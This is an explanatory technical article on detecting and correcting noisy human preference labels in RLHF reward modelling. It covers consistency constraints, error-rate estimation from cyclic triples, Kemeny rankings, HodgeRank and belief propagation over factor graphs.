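# Correcting Noisy Human Preference Labels in Reward Modelling with Logical Consistency Constraints

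## How preference labels train a reward model, and how they can contradict one another

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a response written by a language model. Developers train it on human judgements of which of two responses is better, then use its scores to train the language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model is used in place of the people who made the judgements because it can score far more responses than they could read, but it also learns their mistakes. Many of the judgements are wrong, and some of the wrong ones contradict other judgements in the same dataset, so developers can look for these errors by checking for contradictions instead of collecting new judgements.

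### From two responses to a score

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. A language model that already follows instructions receives a prompt and writes two responses. A person, called the labeller, reads both and picks one. The resulting preference label records only which response the labeller chose, without a score or a reason. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for the singer Demi Lovato's home address, and the labeller chose a refusal over a response that supplied an address.

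To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(A)$ for the score of response A to a given prompt. The model sets

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If the scores are equal, each response wins half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula by assuming that each response makes an impression that varies somewhat from one reading to the next, and that the labeller picks the response that makes the stronger impression. The formula follows exactly if the difference between the two impressions has a logistic distribution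 (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavy tails) centred on $r(A) - r(B)$ with a scale of one. So the model already allows for a careful labeller sometimes choosing the lower-scoring response.

Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding ten points to every response's score changes none of them. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point to a second assumption, that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. A model that gives each response a single score cannot represent preferences that break this rule.

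The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its weights to lower the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big),$$

averaged over all the labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

Suppose the reward model correctly scores A two points above B. If the label favours A, the loss is 0.13. If the labeller clicked the wrong button and B was recorded as the winner, the loss is 2.13. The reversed label also affects the scores more, because the slope of its loss is 0.88, against 0.12 for the correct label. At that gap, it takes about seven correct labels to balance one reversed label. Even if A is so much better that every attentive labeller would choose it, reversing one label in ten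 makes the loss lowest at a gap of about 2.2 ($\ln 9$), and training will narrow any larger gap to that value.

Errors in the reward model's scores also affect the language model, because in the last stage of RLHF the language model learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists label error as an obstacle to reward modelling and warns that a reward model trained on flawed judgements can learn to reward responses that are subtly incorrect or manipulative.

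### Five things that go by the name of noise

Researchers often use "noise" to mean any label they would not have given themselves. The word covers at least five different things, and there is a true answer to recover in only some of them.

A slip is a label that the labeller would take back on a second look. People get tired, misread a response or click the wrong side. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) simulates slips by replacing some labels with random ones. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a model closer to the one needed here, in which each label has some probability of being the reverse of the true preference. If this error rate is $e$ and the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins is $p$, the chance of a recorded label for A is $(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$. With a gap of 2 and an error rate of 10%, that chance falls from 88% to 80%. Slips are the easiest kind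 of noise to correct because a true answer exists and one slip doesn't change the chance that the next label is wrong, so other labels can serve as evidence against it.

When labellers share a bias, a true answer may still exist, but the other labels are poor evidence of it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. If most labellers do this, asking ten of them instead of one mostly repeats the error. A bias also need not cause any contradiction. A labeller who always picks the longer response ranks all responses by length, and that ranking is perfectly transitive. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* when they asked five people which of two blog posts a man had written. The labels were entirely consistent but 60% correct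 on the test set.

Near-ties are pairs in which the two responses are about equally good. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program. The average gap between them across ten reward models that Wang and colleagues trained was 0.0027, so the label is close to a coin flip. Near-ties can make many labels look wrong even when no annotator has made a mistake. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley–Terry-type model with no slips added, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless label. A gap of about 0.68 on every pair would give the same figure. One response in a near-tie is still slightly better, but knowing which one is of little use. It is more useful to recover the fact that the preference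 probability is close to a half.

Labellers sometimes have no preference between the two responses in a pair. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research for an answer given by someone who holds no opinion. One person in their data rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. It is unclear what correcting any of those ratings would mean.

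The remaining cause of contradiction is difference in taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs where labellers had disagreed, and found that individual preference explained more of the disagreement than error did. One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. Another tells the model to pretend to be a database server. In one response the model introduces itself as a server, and in the other it shows a command prompt. Each labeller may have a stable preference in these cases even though the group has no single one. A model could instead learn who prefers which response, or what share of people prefer each. Even this is not always possible. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that comparisons of two responses at a time cannot identify the different types of labeller, and that rankings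 of three or more are necessary.

A single label does not show which of these produced it. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of annotator disagreement, mainly distinguish random from systematic variation, because a model can learn only the systematic part. In practice the two are hard to tell apart. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators explained their labels in a language-understanding task and then checked their own explanations and one another's. The study found that errors were often mixed in with legitimate differences of interpretation. A correction method that treats every minority label as a mistake will therefore remove some real minority preferences as well.

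### Rules that labels can break

A consistency constraint rules out combinations of labels that cannot all be true. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines three such constraints for AI judges, which are language models that give preference labels in place of people. The same constraints apply to human labellers.

The simplest check for contradictions shows a labeller the same pair twice, with the order swapped. A labeller who picks A when it is on the left should still pick A when it is on the right. If the labeller picks the left-hand response both times, one of the two labels is wrong. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) ran a similar check on people rating how similar two responses were. They saw some pairs again after a long delay, in reversed order, and every repeat rating fell within one point of the original on a five-point scale.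 This suggests the raters were fairly consistent, though a one-point tolerance is a looser test than whether a choice flips.

Testing transitivity takes at least three responses to the same prompt. If A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. The three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, of which six correspond to a ranking and two are cycles, such as A beats B, B beats C, C beats A. Liu and colleagues draw each label as an arrow from one response to another, so a set of labels breaks transitivity exactly when the arrows form a loop. A loop can include more than three responses. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, the labels are contradictory even if nobody compared A with C or B with D. Three responses don't always provide a test, however. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a dataset of preferences between long answers, notes that if B beats both A and C, the comparison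 between A and C is irrelevant, since neither result can complete a cycle.

A reversed question asks which response is worse. A labeller who chose A as the better response should choose B as the worse one, so choosing A both times is a contradiction. A likely cause is a misread instruction.

The last group of constraints links answers to different questions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* combines preference labels with a grade of good, normal or bad for each response, and a response graded normal cannot beat one graded good. The paper discards the few pairs that break this rule. It keeps cases where two people both prefer A to B and grade A good, but one grades B normal and the other grades it bad, because they disagree only about the size of the gap. Wen and colleagues use a constraint of this kind on mathematics problems, where two solutions with different final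 answers cannot both be correct.

### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint gives a forbidden combination a probability of zero. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024), a work on choice theory, expresses transitivity as the kind of logical clause this requires: either A does not beat B, or B does not beat C, or A beats C. If the labels break the clause, at least one of them must be wrong, but the clause doesn't show which.

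A soft constraint makes a contradictory combination of labels less likely without ruling it out, for example by multiplying its probability by $e^{-\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 0$ the constraint has no effect, at $\lambda = 3$ it cuts the probability to about a twentieth, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches a hard constraint. Wen and colleagues do the equivalent by scoring a set of labels on how well a language model can predict each label from all the others, then subtracting the number of contradictions. A contradiction can therefore remain if removing it would lower the predictability score by more than the penalty. Too many remained in their experiments, so they added a step that replaces a contradictory pair of labels with the best-scoring consistent combination, which comes close to imposing a hard constraint.

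The more certain we are that a constraint holds, the more strictly we should enforce it. Two different answers to the same arithmetic problem cannot both be right, but transitivity is less certain. Raheja and Pochhi note that human preferences form cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons. For example, someone might sincerely prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its brevity. Enforcing transitivity as a hard constraint would change at least one of these correct labels and so introduce an error. Even the swapped-order check is unreliable for ties, because a labeller who must choose between two equally good responses may well choose differently the second time.

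### Pairs that no constraint reaches

The main limitation of this approach is that no constraint applies to a pair that shares no response or claim with any other pair. If a prompt has two responses and one labeller compared them once, either label is consistent with the rest of the dataset, so checking for contradictions doesn't change the probability that the label is right.

The standard procedure collects two responses to each prompt, so it produces such pairs. The training set of human preferences that Wen and colleagues used as a baseline has only one human label per pair. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their two datasets because in the more widely used ones the same person seldom judges the same output twice. Some datasets are better connected, such as the summary comparisons that Liu and colleagues used, which average about six per item, enough to look for cycles. For other datasets,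 a developer would have to pay to collect a third response or to have some pairs labelled again. A reward model can still provide evidence that an isolated label is wrong by generalising from similar prompts, though this is a different kind of evidence from a contradiction. Noise-robust training, which limits the harm from wrong labels without explicit constraints, can use this evidence.

AISI asks how Wen and colleagues' method relates to belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities between linked uncertain statements. For human preference labels, the practical question is whether developers can use contradictions between labels to estimate how often labellers err and to correct the wrong labels, even when labellers share their errors or the constraints are in doubt. Developers also need to know whether this works better than training a reward model to tolerate the noise.

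## What contradictions reveal when errors are independent: theory

In the simplest case, the responses to a prompt have a single true order from best to worst, and each preference label reverses the true preference with the same probability $e$, independently of the other labels. Human labellers are less predictable, since they share biases, guess at near-ties and differ in taste. But under these assumptions we can calculate exactly how much evidence a contradiction provides. Cycles give a good estimate of how often labellers err, but they are much less useful for finding the wrong labels unless labellers compare many responses to the same prompt.

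### Estimating the error rate from cycles

Let the true order be A, B, C, and let a labeller compare all three pairs. The cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" occurs when the labeller gets the first two pairs right and the third wrong, which has probability $(1-e)^2e$. The opposite cycle requires errors on A–B and B–C and a correct label on A–C, which has probability $e^2(1-e)$. The chance of a cycle is therefore

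$$c = (1-e)^2e + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e).$$

The result is the same for every true order, so a developer doesn't need to know the order to use it. It is enough to count the share of triples that are cyclic and solve for the error rate:

$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-4c}}{2}.$$

If 16% of triples are cyclic, the equation gives an error rate of 20% without any trusted labels. It also has a second solution, $1-e$, because labellers who are wrong 80% of the time produce as many cycles as labellers who are wrong 20% of the time. To choose between the two, the developer has to assume that labellers are right more often than not.

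With 1,000 triples from separate prompts and a true error rate of 20%, the standard error of the estimate is 1.9 percentage points. Checking about 430 labels against trusted answers would give the same precision. The estimate is less precise when labellers make more errors, because the cycle rate barely changes as $e$ approaches one half. At an error rate of 40%, the same 1,000 triples give a standard error of 6.8 percentage points.

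Comparing all pairs among many responses to one prompt gives a more precise estimate of the error rate $e$ than spending the same number of labels on separate triples. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, study the model used here, in which the better of two items wins with a fixed probability. When labellers compare all pairs among $n$ responses, the expected number of cyclic triples is $\binom{n}{3}e(1-e)$. The variance they give for large $n$ implies a standard error for $e$ of about $\sqrt{3e(1-e)}/n$. Someone who knew the true order and counted the wrong labels would have an only slightly smaller standard error, $\sqrt{2e(1-e)}/n$. For a 20% error rate, the 435 labels from comparing 30 responses give a standard error of 2.5 points, while the same number of labels spread over 145 separate triples gives 5.1 points.

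When labellers have compared all pairs, counting cyclic triples is enough because every longer cycle contains a cycle of three, as Chatterjee and Bhattacharya note. Statisticians often report the count as the Kendall–Smith coefficient of consistency, which is one minus the ratio of cyclic triples to the largest number possible. For large $n$, at most about a quarter of the triples can be cyclic, so under this model the coefficient approaches $1-4e(1-e)$, or $(1-2e)^2$.

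The estimate also works when some pairs are missing, provided that enough complete triples remain. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026) shows that if each pair has the same independent chance $q$ of being in the data, the cycle rate among complete triples is an unbiased estimate of the rate among all triples. But only a share $q^3$ of the triples will be complete, so comparing 40% of the pairs leaves 6.4% of the triples.

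A more serious problem is that labellers make more errors on close pairs than on easy ones. Suppose that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with no slips, and that A scores 1.39 higher than B, which scores 1.39 higher than C. Labellers then pick the lower-scoring response 20% of the time on A–B and B–C, but only 6% of the time on A–C. These triples are cyclic 7.5% of the time, so the formula gives an error rate of 8%, but the true average is 15%. The formula underestimates because a single error causes a cycle only when it is on A–C, where errors are rarest.

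Pokharel and colleagues consider the extreme version of this, in which responses sit at equal intervals on a Bradley–Terry scale that lengthens as $n$ grows. The share of cyclic triples then falls as $1/n^2$, because most pairs are too far apart for anyone to get wrong. When they had three language models compare homeless households and emergency patients by urgency, the share stayed roughly constant as $n$ increased. This result can't distinguish a constant error rate from the Bradley–Terry model, because they varied $n$ by drawing random subsets from a fixed set of comparisons, and the expected share in a random subset equals the share in the whole set under any error model.

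### Detecting an error without locating it

A developer who knows the error rate can calculate the posterior label probability, which is the probability that a label is right given all the others. Suppose $e = 0.2$ and all six orders of A, B and C are equally likely before anyone compares them. By Bayes' rule, each order's probability after the comparisons is proportional to the probability of getting those labels if that order is the true one.

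Suppose the labels form the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A". Three orders (ABC, BCA and CAB) contradict one label each, and each had a probability of $(1-e)^2e = 0.128$ of producing this cycle. The other three contradict two labels each and had a probability of $e^2(1-e) = 0.032$. The label "A beats B" is wrong in one of the first three orders and in two of the others, so

$$P(\text{"A beats B" is wrong}) = \frac{(1-e)^2e + 2e^2(1-e)}{3e(1-e)} = \frac{1+e}{3} = 0.4.$$

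By symmetry, each of the other two labels also has a 40% chance of being wrong. The developer knows that the triple contains an error, but reversing any one label would remove an error 40% of the time and introduce one 60% of the time.

Now suppose the labels are consistent: A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. The chance that "A beats C" is wrong falls to

$$\frac{e^2(2-e)}{1-e+e^2} = 8.6\%,$$

because if C is really better than A, at least one of the other two labels must be wrong as well. The same calculation for "A beats B" and "B beats C" gives exactly $e$, so they remain at 20%. Their agreement with the rest of the triple provides no evidence in their favour.

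So with three responses and a single error rate below one half, every label is more likely to be right than wrong, whatever the combination of labels. A developer who wants to minimize wrong labels should therefore leave them all unchanged. The calculation is still useful because it separates labels with an 8.6% chance of being wrong from those with a 40% chance, and the developer can give the first kind more weight when training the reward model.

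The two unchanged labels both compare neighbours in the order. When A and B are neighbours, every other response is either better than both or worse than both, so if a labeller reverses them, no third response can contradict the label. A perfect labeller would produce the same labels if the true order were B, A, C. *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) gives this as the reason not to expect to recover the exact order from noisy comparisons, since the data contain only one noisy bit about which of two neighbours is better.

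The share of such pairs is $2/n$, so adding responses reduces it, from two-thirds with three responses to a fifth with ten. But every order has neighbouring pairs, and the only way to get more evidence about a neighbouring pair is to label it again. If three people with independent errors label a pair and the majority decides, an error rate of 20% falls to 10.4%.

### Locating an error with a fourth response

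Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and the labeller makes one mistake, recording that D beats A. This creates two cyclic triples. In one, A beats B, B beats D and D beats A. In the other, A beats C, C beats D and D beats A. Two is the most that four responses can have when labellers can't declare ties, according to *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017). The label "D beats A" is the only one in both cycles. If the developer drops it, the remaining five labels fit the order A, B, C, D, and dropping any other single label leaves a cycle.

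The same calculation as before, now over the 24 possible orders with $e = 0.2$, gives each label's chance of being wrong.

| Label | Cyclic triples containing it | Probability that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| D beats A | 2 | 65% |
| A beats B | 1 | 35% |
| C beats D | 1 | 35% |
| A beats C | 1 | 20% |
| B beats D | 1 | 20% |
| B beats C | 0 | 20% |

"D beats A" is now more likely to be wrong than right, so reversing it is worthwhile, but the evidence is far from conclusive. The order A, B, C, D, which contradicts only one label, has a probability of 31%, while six other orders that contradict two labels each have a combined probability of 47%. The single-error explanation becomes more likely with more careful labellers, and at an error rate of 5% the chance that "D beats A" is wrong rises to 87%.

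How easily an error can be found depends on which label is wrong. If the labeller had reversed A–C instead, D would still lose to everything, and the cycle among A, B and C would be as ambiguous as before, with each of its labels having a 40% chance of being wrong. If the labeller had reversed A–B, there would be no cycle. When all other labels are correct, a reversed label creates one cyclic triple for each response ranked between the two it compares. Errors about responses far apart in the ranking are therefore the easiest to find. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to clean the labels of AI judges.

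The overall benefit from four responses is small. At an error rate of 20%, 43% of four-response prompts contain a cycle, but only half of those (21% of all prompts) have the pattern in the table. Reversing the most suspicious label in each of these lowers the error rate across all prompts from 20% to 18.9%. No method can do better using these labels alone, because this one already makes the more probable choice for every label.

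### The order that contradicts the fewest labels

With more responses, finding the wrong labels by eye becomes impractical. In the general version of the problem, each label is an arrow from the winner to the loser. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles, and a minimum feedback arc set is the smallest such set. In the four-response example, it contains only the arrow from D to A. A cycle of three has three minimum sets of one arrow each, so the cycle doesn't show which label is wrong. *Kernels for Feedback Arc Set In Tournaments* (2009) describes the problem for tournaments, in which every pair has exactly one arrow.

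Reversing the arrows in a minimum set, instead of removing them, also leaves no cycles and gives the order that contradicts the fewest labels. This order is called the Kemeny ranking, after John Kemeny, who proposed it in 1959 to combine several voters' rankings. Because voters can disagree about a pair, each arrow is weighted by its margin of votes, as *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (2026) explains. If five voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, the arrow from A to B has a weight of three. The Kemeny ranking is then the order that reverses the smallest total weight. With one label per pair, every weight is one.

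The reason to prefer this order is statistical. Suppose there are $m$ labels and an order contradicts $k$ of them. If errors are independent and every label has the same error rate, then

$$P(\text{labels} \mid \text{order}) = e^k(1-e)^{m-k}.$$

When $e$ is below one half, each additional contradiction lowers this probability, so the Kemeny ranking is the maximum-likelihood order, the one that makes the observed labels most probable. Braverman and Mossel add that if all orders were equally likely before the labels were observed, the Kemeny ranking is also the most probable order given the labels. The developer can find this ranking without knowing $e$.

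Both conditions matter. If some labellers are more reliable than others, their labels need more weight, which requires an estimate of each labeller's error rate. If errors are more common on close pairs, as in the Bradley–Terry model, a contradiction between two very different responses counts for more than one between similar responses, and the order with the fewest contradictions may not be the most likely. Even when both conditions hold, the best order may not give the best decision about each label. A cycle of three has three Kemeny rankings, and each reverses a label that is probably right.

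Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of responses. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* shows that the problem is NP-hard even when only three voters rank the items. The difficulty doesn't come from the weights. When three voters split two to one on every pair, all the margins are equal, and *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) shows that the Kemeny rankings are exactly the orders that reverse the fewest arrows.

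Approximation is easier in theory. *Tournament Ranking* (Song, Yang and Zang, 2026) notes that when labellers have compared every pair, the problem has a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum number of contradictions. But the running time given in *Approximation Schemes for the Betweenness Problem in Tournaments and Related Ranking Problems* (2009) includes a factor of roughly $2^{1/\varepsilon^6}$ for a relative error of $\varepsilon$. For an error of 10%, that factor is about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which makes the algorithm impractical.

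This is not much of an obstacle for reward modelling, where each prompt has few responses. Eight responses have 40,320 possible orders, few enough for a computer to check them all. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) uses integer programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find exact minimum feedback arc sets in the comparisons of AI judges. The definition also applies when some pairs have not been compared, but fewer pairs mean fewer cycles to break and more orders that fit equally well.

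### Separating a ranking from a cyclic remainder

HodgeRank avoids the search over orders by fitting scores with least squares. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, start from a number $Y_{ij}$ for the strength of the preference for response $i$ over response $j$. It could be the share of labellers who chose $i$ minus the share who chose $j$, which is 1 or −1 if there is only one label. The method then finds the scores $s$ that minimise

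$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\big(s_i - s_j - Y_{ij}\big)^2,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of labels for that pair. The differences between the fitted scores form the part of the data that agrees with a global ranking. Whatever the scores can't explain is the cyclic remainder. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the data, and the remainder's share measures how badly a ranking fits.

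When labellers have compared every pair once, the fitted score is wins minus losses, divided by $n$. In the four-response example, A and B both score 0.25 and C and D both score −0.25, so the method ranks the responses only roughly. The remainder is 1.5 for "D beats A", 1 for "A beats B" and "C beats D", and 0.5 for the other three labels. These values still rank the labels from most to least suspect in the same way as the exact probabilities in the table. HodgeRank computes them with simple arithmetic instead of a calculation over all 24 possible orders of the responses.

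However, a remainder doesn't always indicate a contradiction. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, the fitted scores are 2/3, 0 and −2/3. The gap between A and C is twice each of the other gaps, but a label records only which item won, so each pair has a remainder of 1/3. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the two cases by adding the three preferences around a triangle. The sum is 3 or −3 if the labels form a cycle and 1 or −1 if they don't.

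The remainder has two components. The curl consists of inconsistencies around triangles, and the harmonic component consists of inconsistencies around longer loops that don't show up in any triangle. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the harmonic component with six items compared in a ring, where each item beats the next and the last beats the first. No three of these items are all compared with one another, so a count of cyclic triples would be zero. The harmonic component disappears when every pair has been compared.

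A large curl with a small harmonic component suggests that the order of closely ranked items is unreliable but the broad ranking is sound. Independent errors on near-ties would produce this pattern, although Jiang and colleagues stress that cycles may also be a genuine feature of people's preferences. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) finds that a test combining all the comparisons is considerably better at detecting data that no ranking fits than the Kendall–Smith count, which has limited power because it uses only local triples.

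HodgeRank can handle missing pairs as long as some chain of comparisons connects every response to every other. Connecting $n$ responses takes at least $n-1$ comparisons, but with only that many, the scores fit the data with no remainder, even if half of the labels are wrong. Each additional pair closes one more independent loop and adds one more check. Connecting four responses takes three comparisons, so labellers who compare all six pairs provide three checks.

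### How close the best order comes to the true one

HodgeRank measures how well a ranking fits the labels, but a good fit doesn't show that the ranking is close to the true order. Braverman and Mossel prove that the ranking that contradicts the fewest labels is close to the true order under certain assumptions. They assume that labellers compare every pair among $n$ items once, that errors are independent, and that each label is right with a probability of at least $1/2 + \gamma$ for some fixed $\gamma > 0$. With high probability, each item's position in this ranking is then within a constant times $\log n$ of its true position, and these distances add up to at most a constant times $n$.

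This matters for correcting labels because the number of pairs in the wrong order can't exceed the total displacement. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs, so if a developer replaces the original labels with those implied by the best order, the share of wrong labels falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$. The original labels' error rate stays at $e$ regardless of $n$. With independent errors and enough responses to the same prompt, a developer can use contradictions to get almost all of the labels right.

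The wrong labels that remain mostly concern items close together in the true ranking, and no algorithm can remove them all. *Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors* (2017) proves that no algorithm can make the expected total displacement grow more slowly than $n$, or make the maximum displacement grow more slowly than $\log n$ with high probability.

The guarantee is also weak for small $n$, because its constants are large. At an error rate of 20%, the argument in the 2007 paper only rules out average displacements above about 100 positions. This places no limit on the errors in an order of ten responses, so a developer would have to calculate those errors directly or estimate them by simulation.

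Sorting is easier when label errors are independent than in the NP-hard worst case, so speed is less of a concern. In *Sorting from Noisy Information*, Braverman and Mossel (2009) give an algorithm that finds the best order in polynomial time with high probability, though the exponent of $n$ in its running time rises steeply as labellers' accuracy approaches chance. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) identifies this steep rise as the algorithm's main limitation. In *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, Penna (2025) gives a much faster algorithm for error rates below 25%. It takes time proportional to $n\log n$, about as long as sorting without errors, and its displacement is within a constant factor of the best possible.

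Braverman and Mossel also show that a version of their algorithm keeps its guarantee without comparing every pair. It needs only a constant times $n\log n$ comparisons, where the constant depends on the error rate. But this version chooses each comparison based on earlier results, whereas a preference dataset has usually been collected before anyone tries to correct it. The guarantee doesn't extend to whichever pairs the labellers happened to compare.

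## Algorithms that pass uncertainty from one label to another

The order that contradicts the fewest labels is the most probable one only if all labellers are equally reliable, and it doesn't show how likely each label is to be wrong. Developers can avoid both limits by using a joint probability distribution over the true preferences that accounts for each labeller's error rate and the strength of each constraint. Message-passing algorithms then estimate how likely each label is to be correct, given all the labels and constraints. These estimates are approximate when constraints overlap, and developers usually have to learn the error rates from the same labels they are correcting.

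### A factor graph for preference labels

A factor graph is a diagram of a probability distribution written as a product of simple terms called factors. It has a node for each unknown, a node for each factor, and a line from each factor to the unknowns it involves. For preference labels, the unknowns are the true preferences $x_{ij}$, where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if response $i$ is better than response $j$ and −1 if it is worse.

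Each recorded label adds a factor. If the labeller has an error rate of $e_k$, the factor is $1-e_k$ when $x_{ij}$ agrees with the label and $e_k$ when it doesn't. Each constraint adds a factor of 1 when the true preferences satisfy it and $\exp(-\lambda_c)$ when they break it. The joint probability is

$$P(x \mid \text{labels}) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{l}(1-e_{k(l)})^{a_l(x)}\,e_{k(l)}^{\,1-a_l(x)}\;\prod_{c}\exp\big(-\lambda_c v_c(x)\big).$$

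Here $k(l)$ is the labeller who gave label $l$, $a_l$ is 1 if the label agrees with $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $v_c$ is 1 if $x$ breaks constraint $c$ and 0 otherwise. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If every triple has a transitivity constraint of infinite weight, only rankings have nonzero probability. If the error rates are also equal, the formula gives the same results as the calculations over all possible orders in the previous section.

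When several people label the same pair, their factors multiply. A labeller who is right 90% of the time shifts the odds by a factor of 9, and one who is right 60% of the time shifts them by a factor of 1.5. Five of the weaker labellers who agree shift the odds by a factor of $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$, so a single stronger labeller who disagrees with them still outweighs them, although the five would win a majority vote.

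### One cycle with unequal labellers

Suppose "A beats B" and "B beats C" come from labellers who are right 90% of the time, and "C beats A" comes from one who is right 60% of the time. These labels form a cycle, and "C beats A" is the one to reverse because it is the most likely to be wrong. If all three labellers were equally reliable, we couldn't tell from the cycle which label to reverse.

Belief propagation, which Judea Pearl proposed in 1982, calculates the answer by sending messages along the lines of the graph. Each message is a list of relative probabilities for the values of one unknown. An unknown $x$ sends a factor $f$ the product of the messages from its other factors. A factor sends an unknown the total weight of all the combinations of its other unknowns:

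$$m_{x\to f}(x)=\prod_{g\neq f} m_{g\to x}(x), \qquad m_{f\to x}(x)=\sum_{\text{other unknowns}} f(x,x',\dots)\prod_{x'\neq x} m_{x'\to f}(x').$$

The posterior probability of each value of $x$ is proportional to the product of all the messages that $x$ receives.

In this example, one transitivity factor connects three unknowns. If C is better than A, the other two labels can't both be right, so the factor sends a weight of $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.19$. If A is better than C, the other two can't both be wrong, so it sends $1 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.99$. Multiplying the ratio of these weights by the label's own odds of $0.6/0.4$ gives odds of 0.29 that "C beats A" is right, so its chance of being wrong rises from 40% to about 78%.

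The same calculation for "A beats B" gives weights of 0.46 and 0.96. The chance that this label is wrong rises from 10% to about 19%, and the chance for "B beats C" rises by the same amount. The cycle therefore makes every label more likely to be wrong, but it has the largest effect on the one from the least reliable labeller.

This result depends on the error rates. If the third labeller were also right 90% of the time, "C beats A" would have a 37% chance of being wrong, and the developer should leave the label unchanged. The result also depends on the constraint's weight. With $\lambda = 3$, the chance that "C beats A" is wrong is 74%, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is 58%.

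### Why overlapping constraints make the answer approximate

A cycle of labels is different from a loop in the factor graph. The graph above has no loops because only one factor connects the three unknowns, so belief propagation is exact on it. Four responses give six pairs and four triples, with each pair in two triples. A message can then travel from A–B through the triple ABC to A–C, through ACD to A–D, and through ABD back to A–B. Belief propagation counts the returning message as new evidence, although part of it came from A–B.

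In the four-response example from the previous section, all six labels fit the order A, B, C, D except "D beats A", and the error rate is 20%. After about ten rounds of messages, belief propagation gives "D beats A" a 72% chance of being wrong, whereas the exact figure is 65%. The other five estimates are within about four percentage points of the exact values. The method therefore correctly identifies the label most likely to be wrong but overestimates that probability.

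With four responses, we can avoid this error by having a computer add up the probabilities of all 24 orders, and eight responses are still manageable. Enumeration is harder when transitivity is a soft constraint, because every combination of preferences then has some probability, including those that contain cycles. The number of combinations grows from 64 for four responses to about 268 million for eight.

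Approximation becomes necessary when the same unknowns affect labels on many prompts. A claim can appear in answers to different questions, and a labeller's unknown error rate affects every label that person gave. *Optimality of Belief Propagation for Crowdsourced Classification* (Ok, Oh and colleagues, 2016) notes that the most probable set of answers would be the optimal estimate for such data, but finding it is computationally intractable.

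Researchers often run belief propagation on graphs with loops, and it works well for decoding turbo codes, a type of error-correcting code. *Loopy Belief Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (2012) reports that the estimates are often good if the messages settle. The estimates sometimes oscillate between two states instead, though this happened on only one of the networks tested. There is no general guarantee that the messages will settle or that the result will be accurate, so a developer should compare the estimates with exact values on a sample of small prompts.

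### Learning how reliable each labeller is

Developers rarely know labellers' error rates, but they can estimate them from how often labellers agree. If three people label the same pairs and make independent errors, labellers 1 and 2 agree with probability $(1+\rho_1\rho_2)/2$, where $\rho_k = 1 - 2e_k$ and $e_k$ is labeller $k$'s error rate. A perfect labeller has $\rho_k = 1$, and one who guesses has $\rho_k = 0$. If labellers 1 and 2 agree on 82% of pairs, and each agrees with labeller 3 on 58%, then $\rho_1\rho_2 = 0.64$ and $\rho_1\rho_3 = \rho_2\rho_3 = 0.16$. These equations give $\rho_1 = \rho_2 = 0.8$ and $\rho_3 = 0.2$, which correspond to the accuracies of 90%, 90% and 60% in the example above.

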